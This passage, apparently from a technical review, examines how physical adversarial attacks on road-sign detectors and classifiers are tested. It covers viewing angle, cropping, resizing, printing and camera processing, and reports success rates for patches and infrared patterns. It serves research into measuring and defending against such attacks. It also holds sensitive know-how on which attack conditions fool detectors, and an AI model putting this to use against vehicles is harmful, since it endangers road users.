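On a straight road, the viewing angle increases as the camera approaches the sign, so the camera sees the sign at a steep angle only when it is close. If the sign is *Z* metres ahead and *d* metres to the side of the camera's path, the angle *θ* is given by tan *θ* = *d*/*Z*. With the sign 3 metres to the side, the angle is 6° at 30 metres, 14° at 12 metres and 31° at 5 metres.

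*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested infrared light on a real sign from realistic camera positions, with the camera 4 to 9 metres in front of the sign and at several distances to the side, which gave angles between 10° and 27°. The success rate fell when the camera was 5 metres back and 2.5 metres to the side. The study attributes this partly to the slightly steeper angle, which made the reflected light less visible.

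A car's camera also differs from a photographer's because it keeps pointing along the road. If the sign faces straight down the road, it is parallel to the camera's sensor, and an ideal lens shows it without narrowing, even when it is far to one side. The sign looks narrower when it isn't parallel to the sensor, for instance on a bend or when it faces another road. Turning the camera towards the sign can therefore distort it more than a straight approach would. Reflections depend on the viewing angle in both cases.

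*AngleRoCL* (2025) reports that most existing patches for stop signs work only at a fixed angle or within a narrow range. Lu and colleagues saw an extreme example in the laboratory. With the camera about 20 cm from a poster of an altered stop sign, YOLO labelled the sign a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from all the others. They called this a simple experiment and left a full test of angle for later work.

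### The edge of the picture, the lens and the background

A sign beside the road leaves the picture before the car reaches it. The sign's horizontal distance from the centre of the picture is *f* × *d*/*Z* pixels. Suppose the camera above produces pictures 1,280 pixels wide and the sign's centre is 3 metres to the side. The sign's outer edge leaves the picture at 5.3 metres and its inner edge at 4.1 metres. Between those distances the picture contains only part of the sign, and at closer range it contains none. Many stationary tests include a view from 1.5 metres, which this car's camera would never capture.

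A model may also miss a clean sign when part of it is out of view. Position can matter even when the whole sign is visible. In AdvScene's reconstructions, shifting the picture horizontally or vertically made patches less successful, and stickers designed to fool a detector can fail near the edge of the picture. In street scenes, the effect of moving the camera also depended on the direction. Moving it one way could make a roadside sign more oblique or push it towards the edge, while moving it the other way did not.

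Real lenses add distortion, which is usually strongest near the edges. A common approximation is

$$r' = r\,(1 + k r^2)$$

where *r* is a point's distance from the centre of an ideal picture, divided by the focal length, and *r*′ is the same distance in the real picture. The constant *k* depends on the lens and is negative for many wide-angle lenses. A sign 3 metres to the side and 5 metres ahead has *r* = 0.6. With *k* = −0.2, its image shrinks by about 22% in the direction away from the centre and by 7% in the other direction. AdvScene varied nine properties of the camera and its position, but lens distortion was not among them. A tester can avoid this gap by using the car's own camera and letting the sign pass through the same part of the picture as it would on the road.

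The background may affect detection too. In the A4 tests, YOLO found 11% of the clean digital crops but 65% of the same crops after the team printed them and photographed the prints from 0.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that YOLO detects a stop sign better against a contrasting background than when the sign fills the picture. Photographing the prints changed both the contrast and the sign's share of the picture, so the test cannot separate the two effects. A red sign against a brick wall and the same sign against the sky could still give different success rates.

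### Pasted patterns and real street photographs

Printing and photographing signs takes time, so many researchers paste patterns into digital pictures instead. In a simple version, they put the pattern on one drawn sign, rotate the sign slightly and paste it at a random place on a background photograph. Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to test whether more realistic pasting gives the same results.

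REAP's 14,651 signs come from 8,433 street photographs taken around the world. The researchers worked out how a pattern should look on each individual sign. To account for the sign's pose, their software traces its outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to the outline and finds four reference points. These points determine a perspective transformation that maps a flat pattern onto the tilted sign. Triangular signs provide only three points, so they get a simpler transformation. The team checked all the results by eye and corrected the errors.

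For the lighting, REAP changes the brightness of each pixel in the pattern:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

*P* is the original value, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The software sets *β* to the 20th percentile of the real sign's pixel values and *α* to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6, then *β* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.4. Black becomes 0.2, white becomes 0.6, and the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast.

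To check the drawing, the team took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. They then drew the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The perspective transformation placed the corners more accurately than two simpler methods did. This check covers the patch's appearance, not its effect on a detector.

The team compared REAP with simple pasting on three detectors, using a version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size. A sign counted only if the detector found it without the patch, and either a missed sign or a wrong class counted as a success. The average success rates were:

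| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple | Faster R-CNN, REAP | YOLOF, simple | YOLOF, REAP | DINO, simple | DINO, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Simple pasting gave higher rates than REAP in every case, but the gap varied too much for a fixed correction. With the smallest patch and Faster R-CNN, the rate for octagonal signs fell from 97.5% with simple pasting to 27.7% with REAP. The rate for large rectangles fell from 84.8% to 10.2%, and for medium rectangles only from 50.8% to 34.0%. Large rectangles therefore appeared much easier to attack than medium ones with simple pasting, but harder with REAP.

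Lighting explains part of the gap. When the researchers left out REAP's lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN. A pattern pasted at full contrast is stronger than the same pattern on a dim or faded sign. The perspective step had a smaller effect. In the simple test, changing the rotation used to build the patterns also shifted the success rate by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

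The signs probably matter too. The simple test builds and scores each pattern on the same drawn sign, whereas in REAP a single pattern has to work on every sign in a class, which contains many real signs with different faces, wear and surroundings.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than researchers had believed. This conclusion holds best for the smallest patch, which covers about 9% of a 91 cm stop sign. The largest patches, close in size to those in earlier road tests, still succeeded on more than 80% of signs. At that size, some of the success may come from covering the sign, whatever the pattern on the patch. In tests on a small research car, *RACF* (2026) treats only patches that cover at least 90% of a stop sign as strong attacks. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed patterns on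 vehicles seen from above, found that any object of similar size produced much of the apparent effect on detection. Testing a plain sticker of the same size in the same place on a road sign would show how much of a patch's effect comes from covering the sign.

REAP has one view of each sign under one set of conditions, so it can't show how an attack's effect changes as the camera approaches the sign. It also compares two digital tests, showing that simple pasting gives different results from more realistic pasting, but measuring the error in either requires printed patches.

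### Digital results against printed signs

*AdvScene* made that comparison in 2026. The team photographed a stop sign, a slow sign, a speed limit sign and four household or office items from many positions. From these clean photographs, they built a 3D model of each scene and added a patch to the object's surface. They also printed the patch, attached it to the real object and took more photographs, about 305 per scene on average. For each photograph, they produced a matching view from the 3D model and a second version with the patch pasted on as a flat picture. They ran the same classifier on all three images and counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

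| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat pasting | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
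| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The worst error came from close, steep views, where flat pasting predicted success in about 60% of cases but the printed patch almost never worked. According to the study, flat pasting keeps the patch too similar to its head-on appearance, whereas a real patch on a surface is seen at an angle and becomes partly unreadable.

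The overall figures make both digital methods look more accurate than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Flat pasting gave results that were too high in two rows and too low in the other six, so it doesn't always exaggerate an attack the way the simple test did in the REAP comparison. The reconstructed scenes were within about 6 points of the printed results up to 3 metres, but 15 to 17 points too high beyond that, where flat pasting was closer. The team suggests that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, and it limits its main conclusions to near and medium distances. Most of a vehicle's approach to a road sign therefore has no well-tested simulation.

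Printing can weaken an attack even when the distance stays the same. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) built patches for five objects, including a stop sign, and photographed them from 0.5 metres. Averaged over two detectors, confidence in the correct object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed as a sticker. For the stop sign, YOLOv3's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch, but only to 0.99 with the printed one. Neither patch would have hidden the sign at the confidence thresholds of 10% to 80% used in the tests described earlier.

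The team gives two causes: printers change the colours, and cameras add noise. On average, 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and its printed version. Photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart also differed in 78.26% of pixels. These percentages count even the smallest change, so the largest single-pixel difference is more informative. It averaged 221 on the 0 to 255 scale for printing and 75 for the repeated photographs.

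Even an unaltered sign can look different in a camera image than in a simulation. Kühr and colleagues found that their infrared attack gave different results in digital and physical tests of a stop sign, largely because reflections and the camera's automatic colour correction changed how the sign's red was recorded. A simulation therefore needs a realistic picture of the clean sign as well as of the attack.

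Digital tests can also underestimate an attack. The DiffSign study pasted its false stop signs into 1,000 pictures, at widths of 60 to 150 pixels and with up to 15° of rotation. For five of seven detectors, the digital and outdoor success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. For the other two, the rate fell from 78.6% digitally to 64% outdoors with YOLO v4, but rose from 42% to 99% with DETR.

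The range of sizes may explain the YOLO v4 result. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the 60 cm poster would be 60 to 150 pixels wide between 10 and 4 metres away, but only 20 pixels wide at 30 metres. The digital test would then leave out the long distances at which YOLO v4 usually failed to report the false sign. The range of sizes can't explain the DETR result, because the attack worked on DETR at every distance outdoors. The random backgrounds and positions in the digital test may have contributed, but the two tests differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

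The gap between digital and printed results was smaller for the edge patterns in *The Outline of Deception*. Their best digital success rate against GTSRB-CNN was 84.1%, compared with 78.3% for the A4 prints. The prints were of selected patterns and were seen from close up, so the gap may not be as small for a full-size sign on the road.

Small samples make all of these comparisons harder to judge. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that most real-world tests of patches are limited and mainly show examples without measuring success rates. In the 2026 study of vehicles seen from above, simulation gave a success rate of 12.1%, while the physical test showed only that the real rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. The physical result is consistent with the simulated rate, but also with a rate close to zero. The study concludes that its physical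 sample was too small to show whether the simulation was accurate.

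## Cropping the sign out of the picture

Before a classifier labels a sign, a person or a program crops the sign out of the picture and resizes the crop. This removes much of the variation caused by distance and angle, so a pattern that seems to work from many viewpoints may succeed partly because of the crop.

### What a tight crop removes

Suppose that a bounding box fits the sign exactly, with its left edge at *x*₀ and a width of *w* pixels. When a program resizes the crop to a width of 32 pixels, a point at horizontal position *x* moves to

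$$u = 32\,\frac{x - x_0}{w}$$

A sticker edge a quarter of the way across the sign is at *x* = *x*₀ + *w*/4, which gives *u* = 8. Because *x*₀ and *w* cancel, the sticker lands on the same input pixels whether the sign is 63 or 507 pixels wide, and on the left or the right of the picture. The same holds vertically.

A tight crop therefore removes all the change in position and most of the change in scale. Only the level of detail still depends on distance, because resizing can't restore detail the camera did not record. In RP2's stationary tests, the level of detail should also have changed little. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign is 63 pixels wide at 12 metres, the farthest position, so every crop had more detail than a 32-pixel input can hold.

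Cropping and resizing the image removes only part of the slant. Seen from 60° to one side, a sign looks half as wide as it is tall. Resizing the crop to a square stretches the sign back to full width, but with only half of its horizontal detail. The nearer side of the sign also still looks larger than the farther side because of perspective. For a stop sign viewed at 60° from 5 feet, the steepest of RP2's positions, the nearer side appears about 1.55 times as large as the farther one. At 15° and 15 feet, the ratio is only 1.04.

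Cropping also removes most of the background. A stop sign fills 83% of a square drawn tightly around it and a circular sign fills 79%, so the background shows only in the corners. A triangular sign fills half of its bounding box.

### Running RP2's pictures through detectors

In an October 2017 study, Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 paper's pictures, and the detectors found every altered sign. They also ran the detectors on the videos from RP2's drive-by tests.

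The team first used the low-resolution videos on the RP2 website. Both detectors found signs altered with a poster or stickers about as well as real ones. The RP2 team then supplied the full-resolution videos on request. YOLO did better on these, and Faster R-CNN found even small, distant signs. As the sign shrank in the picture, YOLO began to miss it well before Faster R-CNN did.

Lu and colleagues made these comparisons by eye. They published the videos with the detectors' boxes drawn on them but gave no detection rates, and they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test. Visual inspection is enough to rule out an attack that hides the sign in most frames, but it could easily miss a smaller effect, such as hiding the sign in an extra 10% of frames.

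The test also changed more than the crop. RP2's patterns had been built against two particular classifiers, so running other models on them also tested whether the attack transferred. The attack's goal no longer applied either, because YOLO could not output "speed limit 45". It had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs whose only road sign category is the stop sign. The result is strong evidence that RP2's patterns did not hide signs from these two detectors, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the crop.

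### Four objections to the cropped test

Lu and colleagues gave four reasons why a tight crop followed by a classifier is a poor substitute for a detector. The crop removes the effects of scale and position, the classifier's input has few pixels, a real detector's boxes are inaccurate, and the crop hides the background.

In RP2's stationary test of the abstract stickers against GTSRB-CNN, Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign head-on from seven distances between 5 and 40 feet. The classifier output the attacker's label at all seven, with 88% to 99% confidence. The eightfold change in distance made almost no difference, as the argument about scale predicts for tightly cropped images. The test's three failures all came in photographs taken at an angle, one at 45° and two at 15°. The distortion at 15° is slight, so reflections or lighting may have caused those two.

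Lu and colleagues accept that a detector's box could also reduce the effects of distance and angle for flat objects such as signs. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate RP2's results, but those results show how well the pattern and the crop together tolerate distance. Tolerance without the crop would have to be measured again.

Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to suspect the crop. Images that fool a classifier must be rare among natural images, or the classifier would do badly in ordinary tests. A pattern works from many viewpoints only if the classifier errs at almost every combination of distance and two viewing angles. Lu and colleagues saw no reason for rare errors to line up this way, and thought it simpler to suppose that the crop had removed most of the variation. But an attack such as RP2 searches specifically for patterns that work across many views, so it can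 find them even if they are rare. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues hid stop signs from YOLO v2 in 63.5% to 85.6% of uncropped frames, which shows that such patterns exist even for detectors.

The objection about resolution is weaker. Nearly every pixel of a tight crop shows the sign, so with an input of 32 by 32 pixels an attacker may need to change only a few of them. Lu and colleagues contrasted this with a version of YOLO that divides a 448-pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid, so that each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. But most of those pixels can be street. If a frame 1,280 pixels wide is shrunk to 448, a stop sign 63 pixels wide shrinks to 22, which is narrower than the sign in the classifier's crop.

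The RP2 attack also worked on Inception-v3, a general-purpose classifier with a much larger standard input of 299 by 299 pixels. When a microwave oven had an RP2 sticker on it, Inception-v3 labelled the oven a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. A small input was not necessary here, though it may make an attack easier.

The evidence suggests that background matters more to detectors than to classifiers. In their July 2017 tests, Lu and colleagues found that YOLO missed some clean signs only after cropping had removed the background. *SLAP* (2020), a study of patterns projected onto stop signs, kept the signpost in the pictures used to build its attack because earlier research had found that the post helps a detector. By contrast, *Inverse Compositional Spatial Transformer Networks* (2016) trained a network to straighten and re-crop misaligned pictures of German signs before classifying them. For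 stop signs, the network learned to zoom in until the background outside the octagon was gone.

None of these tests measured whether visible background protects a model against an altered sign. A detector might use the post and the street to recognise a stop sign whose face is confusing, but the evidence so far concerns clean signs or the design of attacks.

### How far off a box can be

The objection about inaccurate boxes can be put into numbers. Researchers usually score a detector's box by its overlap with the true box, a measure known as intersection over union:

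$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{A_I}{A_U}$$

Here *A*ᴵ is the area the two boxes share and *A*ᵁ is the area they cover together. A perfect box scores 1, and detections commonly count as correct if they score at least 0.5.

Take a square box of the right size that is too far to one side by a fraction *s* of its width. If the true box has an area of 1, the two boxes share an area of 1 − *s* and together cover 1 + *s*:

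$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

A score of 0.5 gives *s* = 1/3. A detector's box can therefore be a third of a sign's width too far to the left and still count as correct. If a program then crops the image to that box and resizes the crop to 32 pixels, the sign is almost 11 pixels out of place and a third of it is missing.

A box can also be the wrong size. If it is centred on the sign but *k* times too wide and too tall, it contains the whole sign. In units of the sign's area, the shared area is 1 and the combined area is *k*², so the score is 1/*k*². At a score of 0.5, *k* is 1.41, so the sign fills half of the crop's area and is about 23 pixels wide in a 32-pixel input.

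| Lowest accepted score | Largest sideways shift | Shift in a 32-pixel input | Largest shift if equal in both directions | Largest centred box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of the width | 10.7 pixels | 5.9 pixels each way | 1.41 times too wide |
| 0.75 | 14% | 4.6 pixels | 2.4 pixels each way | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.7 pixels | 0.9 pixels each way | 1.05 times |

These are the largest errors each threshold allows, but typical errors are smaller. Lu and colleagues knew of no research on how a detector's box errors are distributed, though they noted that detectors' scores fall quickly as the threshold rises.

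*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) reports similar results for a sign recogniser tested on night-time video from Indian roads. The recogniser's mean average precision, which combines how many signs a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, was 73.12% at a threshold of 0.5 but 45.79% when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On dark rural roads, the figures were 56.60% and 26.47%. Many boxes that count as correct at 0.5 are therefore too inaccurate to pass a stricter threshold.

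An error of a few pixels in the crop matters most when the sign is far away. If the box is 3 pixels too far to one side, the pattern moves by about 1 pixel in a 32-pixel input when the sign is 100 pixels wide, but by almost 5 when the sign is 20 pixels wide. Hand cropping removes an error that would be largest early in the approach, when the car has the most time to react.

### RP2's test with random crops

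The first version of the RP2 paper did not explain how the team had cropped its pictures, so Lu and colleagues inferred it from yellow boxes drawn tightly around the signs in a set of drive-by frames. In the final version, Eykholt and colleagues explain that they added those boxes as a visual guide. They also confirm that they cropped every picture by hand, so Lu and colleagues were right about the crop even though the boxes were poor evidence for it.

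The RP2 team then retested the abstract stickers with pseudo-random crops, each containing at least most of the sign. The table compares the results with those for hand cropping in the stationary test. The hand-cropped rates for any wrong label come from counting the labels the paper lists for each position.

| Classifier | Attacker's label, hand crop | Attacker's label, random crop | Any wrong label, hand crop | Any wrong label, random crop |
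|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 87% | 100% |

The stickers did not need a perfect crop to fool these classifiers, probably in part because RP2 includes random crops among the pictures it uses to build a pattern, which gave the patterns some tolerance to misplaced boxes. The targeted rates still fell by 30 and 20 percentage points, so a success rate from hand-cropped pictures is probably too high for a system whose boxes are less accurate.

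The size of the fall is less certain. The paper does not report how many pictures the new test used, how much the crops varied, or the results for clean signs cropped in the same way. The clean-sign results matter because GTSRB-CNN's rate for any wrong label rose from 87% to 100%. If poor crops only weakened the attack, this rate should have fallen. Poor cropping alone may have caused some of the errors, and a classifier might make the same errors on a clean sign.

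Random crops simulate a misplaced bounding box but not a failure to detect the sign, so the new test doesn't show whether a detector would have passed the altered sign to the classifier at all. A detector's errors also may not be random. It might consistently draw its boxes too large, or the stickers might shift the box.

### Recognisers that detect first and classify second

In their October 2017 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that an attack on a sign classifier is of no particular interest by itself, because no application has to label close crops of signs. They made an exception for classifiers in a detection system. Several sign recognisers include such a classifier, so attacks on classifiers are more relevant than the rest of the argument suggests.

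In a two-stage recogniser, a detector draws a box around each sign, and a separate classifier labels the cropped signs. A single-stage recogniser does both jobs with one model. According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, the two-stage design works better when there are many sign types.

Many researchers call Faster R-CNN a two-stage detector because it first proposes regions and then labels them. Both steps belong to one model that takes in the whole picture, however, and the near-infrared study lists Faster R-CNN as a single-stage system.

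Mishra and colleagues built a two-stage sign recogniser. A YOLOv8 detector first finds the signs in the frame without identifying them. The software discards any box less than 15 pixels wide or tall, which at a focal length of 1,000 pixels excludes stop signs more than about 51 metres away. It then enlarges each remaining box by 20% of its width on each side and 20% of its height above and below, resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels, and passes it to a ResNet-50 classifier that distinguishes 41 types of sign.

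The team added this margin to give the classifier some background and to make it less sensitive to small errors in the box. The geometry supports the second reason, because a box of the right size can be off by 20% of the sign's width before the crop loses any of the sign. With the largest sideways shift that a score of 0.5 allows, the crop loses 13% of the sign's width instead of the 33% it would lose without the margin.

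With the margin, a sign in a perfectly placed box fills only 71% of the crop's width, so it gets fewer of the input pixels. The margin is also cut off at the edge of the frame, where a roadside sign appears just before the car reaches it. If a box 100 pixels wide and 100 tall touches the right-hand edge, the crop is 120 pixels wide and 140 tall. The sign is then off centre, and resizing the crop to a square stretches it sideways by 17%.

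*Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) describes a similar design. Its detector sorts signs into four broad groups, and a small classifier, MobileNetV3-small, assigns each crop to one of 35 types. The detector's grouping mistakes matter little because the classifier makes the final decision.

A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, succeeds against such a system only if the detector finds the altered sign and the classifier gives it the attacker's label. If the detector finds the sign in 80% of frames and the classifier gives that label to 70% of the resulting crops, the attack succeeds in 56% of frames. A hiding attack only has to defeat the detector, so the success rate against the classifier alone is of little use for judging it. For a targeted attack, that rate is an upper limit only if the tester used the crops that the detector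 would have supplied.

### How later tests made their crops

In their 2018 road test, Sitawarin and colleagues cropped the signs with a circle-finding program, so their success rates already include any errors it made in placing its boxes. The classifier still gave their most effective signs the attacker's label in more than 90% of detections. This supports RP2's finding that an attack can work without hand cropping, at least when the program finds the sign and the classifier is confident.

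In *SLAP*, the researchers drew a box around the stop sign by hand, and a tracking program then followed the sign through the video. Two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, received the crops, while two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, received whole frames.

In the road test, a car approached the sign from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. Under attack, both classifiers failed to report a stop sign in 100% of frames, and both detectors failed in more than 77%. Lu and colleagues would expect the attack to succeed more often against classifiers, but the team computed a separate projection for each model, so the crop is only one possible cause of the difference.

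In the near-infrared study, published at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, the team projected patterns of infrared squares onto a sign. For stationary tests, they used ten patterns for each attack goal and photographed the sign from a few metres away. Every pattern worked indoors, and between 80% and 100% worked outdoors, depending on the goal. As a control, the team checked that the models still read the sign correctly under infrared light with no pattern.

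The team then filmed the sign from a car that started 30 metres away:

| Attack goal | Kind of model | Success at 10 km/h | Success at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit look lower | Classifier | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit look higher | Classifier | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | Classifier | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong label | Classifier | 84.8% | 84.4% |
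| Hide the sign | Detector | 79.8% | 85.7% |

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* presents its classifier results as tests of two-stage systems, but it names no detector to supply the crops. Its digital tests used images from GTSRB and LISA in which the sign already filled most of the frame. For the driving tests, it reports success over "all cropped frames" without explaining who or what made the crops. That wording also covers the hiding attack, even though the attack targets a detector, which doesn't need cropped images.

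The high rates are hard to apply to a car because the paper doesn't explain how the pictures were cropped. If the team cropped them by hand, the rates are for a classifier given ideal boxes. If a detector made the crops, the count may leave out frames in which it missed the sign. When building its patterns, the team simulated shifts of up to 5 pixels in pictures 224 pixels wide, but this was to allow for a badly aligned projection. It would also be a small allowance for box error, since a sideways shift of 5 pixels still gives an overlap score of 0.96.

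Measuring the effect of the crop directly is not difficult, and researchers have done it for vehicles. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) used surveillance cameras to locate vehicles on the road, and enlarged the detector's boxes by different margins before passing the crops to a second model. A 10% margin was most accurate for locating the vehicles' centres, and 15% for their corners. Larger margins made the results worse, particularly for distant vehicles, because the crop contained more background and fewer pixels of the vehicle.

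RP2's test with random crops appears to have produced the only published attack success rate for altered road signs under deliberately varied crops. A tester could get a better measurement by taking existing frames of a clean and an altered sign, shifting and enlarging the crops by known amounts, and running the same classifier on all of them.

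## Resizing, resolution and camera processing

A camera blurs, recolours and often compresses the image of a sign before anyone crops the sign out of it. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 security studies of camera systems and found that attack research often overlooks these steps. They also criticise tests with phones and semi-professional cameras, which they consider unrealistic substitutes for the camera in a car.

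### From the lens to the model's input

The lens spreads the light from each point of the scene over a small area. As Cheng, Hu and colleagues explain in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), many cameras then blur the light a little more with an anti-aliasing filter, and each element of the sensor averages the light that falls on it. These effects turn thin black and white stripes grey, but they change a large patch only near its edges, where its colour mixes with that of the sign.

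A sensor element measures brightness but not colour, so the manufacturer puts a coloured filter over each one. In the common Bayer pattern, every block of four elements has two green filters, one red and one blue. The camera then estimates the other two colours at each element from neighbouring elements, which is called demosaicing. Because only a quarter of the elements measure red, fine red details can blur or take on false colours, while a large red patch keeps its colour.

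Some car cameras use other colour filters, such as one red and three clear ones. Such a camera can't distinguish green from blue, so a pattern that relies on that difference could work when filmed with a phone but fail with the car's camera. In their 2024 review, Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that took the colour filters into account.

The camera's image signal processor also adjusts exposure, contrast and colour balance, which affects both fine and coarse patterns. Overexposure can erase even a large pale sticker on a white part of the sign, and colour correction can change the colour of a whole patch, as it changed the red of the stop sign in the 2026 infrared tests by Kühr and colleagues. The processor may also sharpen edges and remove noise, which smooths faint textures.

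Many systems then compress the picture. JPEG compression divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores fine detail less precisely than gradual changes. It usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Video compression also reuses parts of earlier frames. Large, high-contrast patches mostly survive compression, but faint, fine patterns may not. Strong compression also adds block edges that are not on the sign.

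The last step is resizing to the model's input. For a distant sign, it can remove more detail than all the others.

### A sticker in pixels

Take a frame 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A stop sign 30 metres away is 25 pixels wide, and a sticker one sixth of the sign's height is about 4.2 pixels tall. If the detector's input is 416 pixels wide, the software shrinks everything by the same factor:

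$$\frac{416}{1280} = 0.325 \qquad 25 \times 0.325 \approx 8 \qquad \frac{25}{6} \times 0.325 \approx 1.4$$

The detector receives a sign 8 pixels wide with a sticker 1.4 pixels tall. The sticker can fill at most one row of pixels completely, and the rest blends with the sign around it. A shape cut into the sticker's edge would disappear.

This calculation assumes that the software keeps the picture's proportions and fills the rest of a square input with a plain border. If it instead stretches a 1,280 by 720 frame to fill the square, the sign becomes 8 pixels wide and 14 pixels tall, and the sticker becomes 2.4 pixels tall. A tester should therefore report the resizing method as well as the input size.

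The sticker's height in pixels depends on the model as much as on the distance:

| Distance | Sign in the frame | Sticker, 416-pixel detector | Sticker, 640-pixel detector | Sticker, 32-pixel crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 1.4 pixels | 2.1 pixels | 5.3 pixels |
| 12 m | 63 pixels | 3.4 pixels | 5.3 pixels | 5.3 pixels |
| 6 m | 127 pixels | 6.9 pixels | 10.6 pixels | 5.3 pixels |

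An input of 416 by 416 pixels has 169 times as many pixels as one of 32 by 32, but with this camera the sign is less than 32 pixels wide in the larger input until the car is 7.7 metres away. With a 640-pixel input, that distance is 12 metres. At 30 metres, the camera recorded only 4.2 pixels of the sticker, so part of the small classifier's advantage comes from enlarging the image, which adds no detail.

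Low resolution affects thin patterns most. The edge patterns in *The Outline of Deception* cover less than 10% of the image on average. On a circular sign that fills the picture, a ring covering 10% of the image is about 3% as wide as the sign. The ring would be about 4 pixels wide in the study's 128-pixel inputs, 1 pixel wide in a 32-pixel input, and a quarter of a pixel wide on a sign 8 pixels across.

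### Aliasing and the choice of resizing method

When software shrinks a picture, it replaces several pixels with one. If it calculates each new pixel from too few of the original ones, a fine pattern can turn into a coarser one that wasn't in the picture. This error is called aliasing, and it also causes the false bands that sometimes appear in videos of striped shirts.

Suppose that a sign has vertical stripes, each two pixels wide in the frame, and the software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width. Every group of four pixels becomes one. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single pixel, here the third of the four. Simple bilinear resizing blends the two pixels closest to the centre of the group. Area resizing averages all four. The rows of the table show what happens as the sign moves sideways by one pixel at a time:

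| Four pixels in the frame | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, black, white, white | White | Grey | Grey |
| Black, white, white, black | White | White | Grey |
| White, white, black, black | Black | Grey | Grey |
| White, black, black, white | Black | Black | Grey |

Every group contains the same four pixels, so the striped area becomes one solid colour. With nearest-neighbour resizing, that colour can switch from white to black when the sign moves by one pixel. Area resizing always gives grey, which removes the stripes but adds nothing false. On a sticker much wider than four pixels, all three methods give the same result except near the edges.

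When shrinking a picture with bilinear resizing, some software widens the filter so that every pixel contributes, while other software blends only the nearest pixels. Two testers who both use "bilinear" resizing could therefore give the same model different inputs from the same photograph.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small change in size can stop an adversarial pattern from working. A digital patch pasted into a satellite picture made a Faster R-CNN detector report false objects and miss real ones. Shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely, even with "box" resizing, a form of area averaging that harmed the patch least of the six methods tested.

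The team built most of its patches without varying their scale, which probably made them fragile, although adding random scaling to some patches did not help. Printed versions 1.2 metres wide failed in every frame of drone video, most of it filmed from about 120 metres up. Close-up phone photographs of the prints did produce false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the patterns, and the team suspects that the change of scale caused the failure.

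### Tests on digital patterns

Many studies of compression and resizing change the pixels directly, with no printer or camera. These changes can be much fainter and finer than a printed sign could reproduce, so the results don't necessarily apply to signs on the road.

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often undid small digital changes, but not larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) included German road signs in a similar test. Compression reduced the attacks' success at first, but the success rate rose again once compression passed a certain level. The study suggests that the compression itself had started causing errors. A tester who compressed only the altered pictures would wrongly attribute those errors to the attack.

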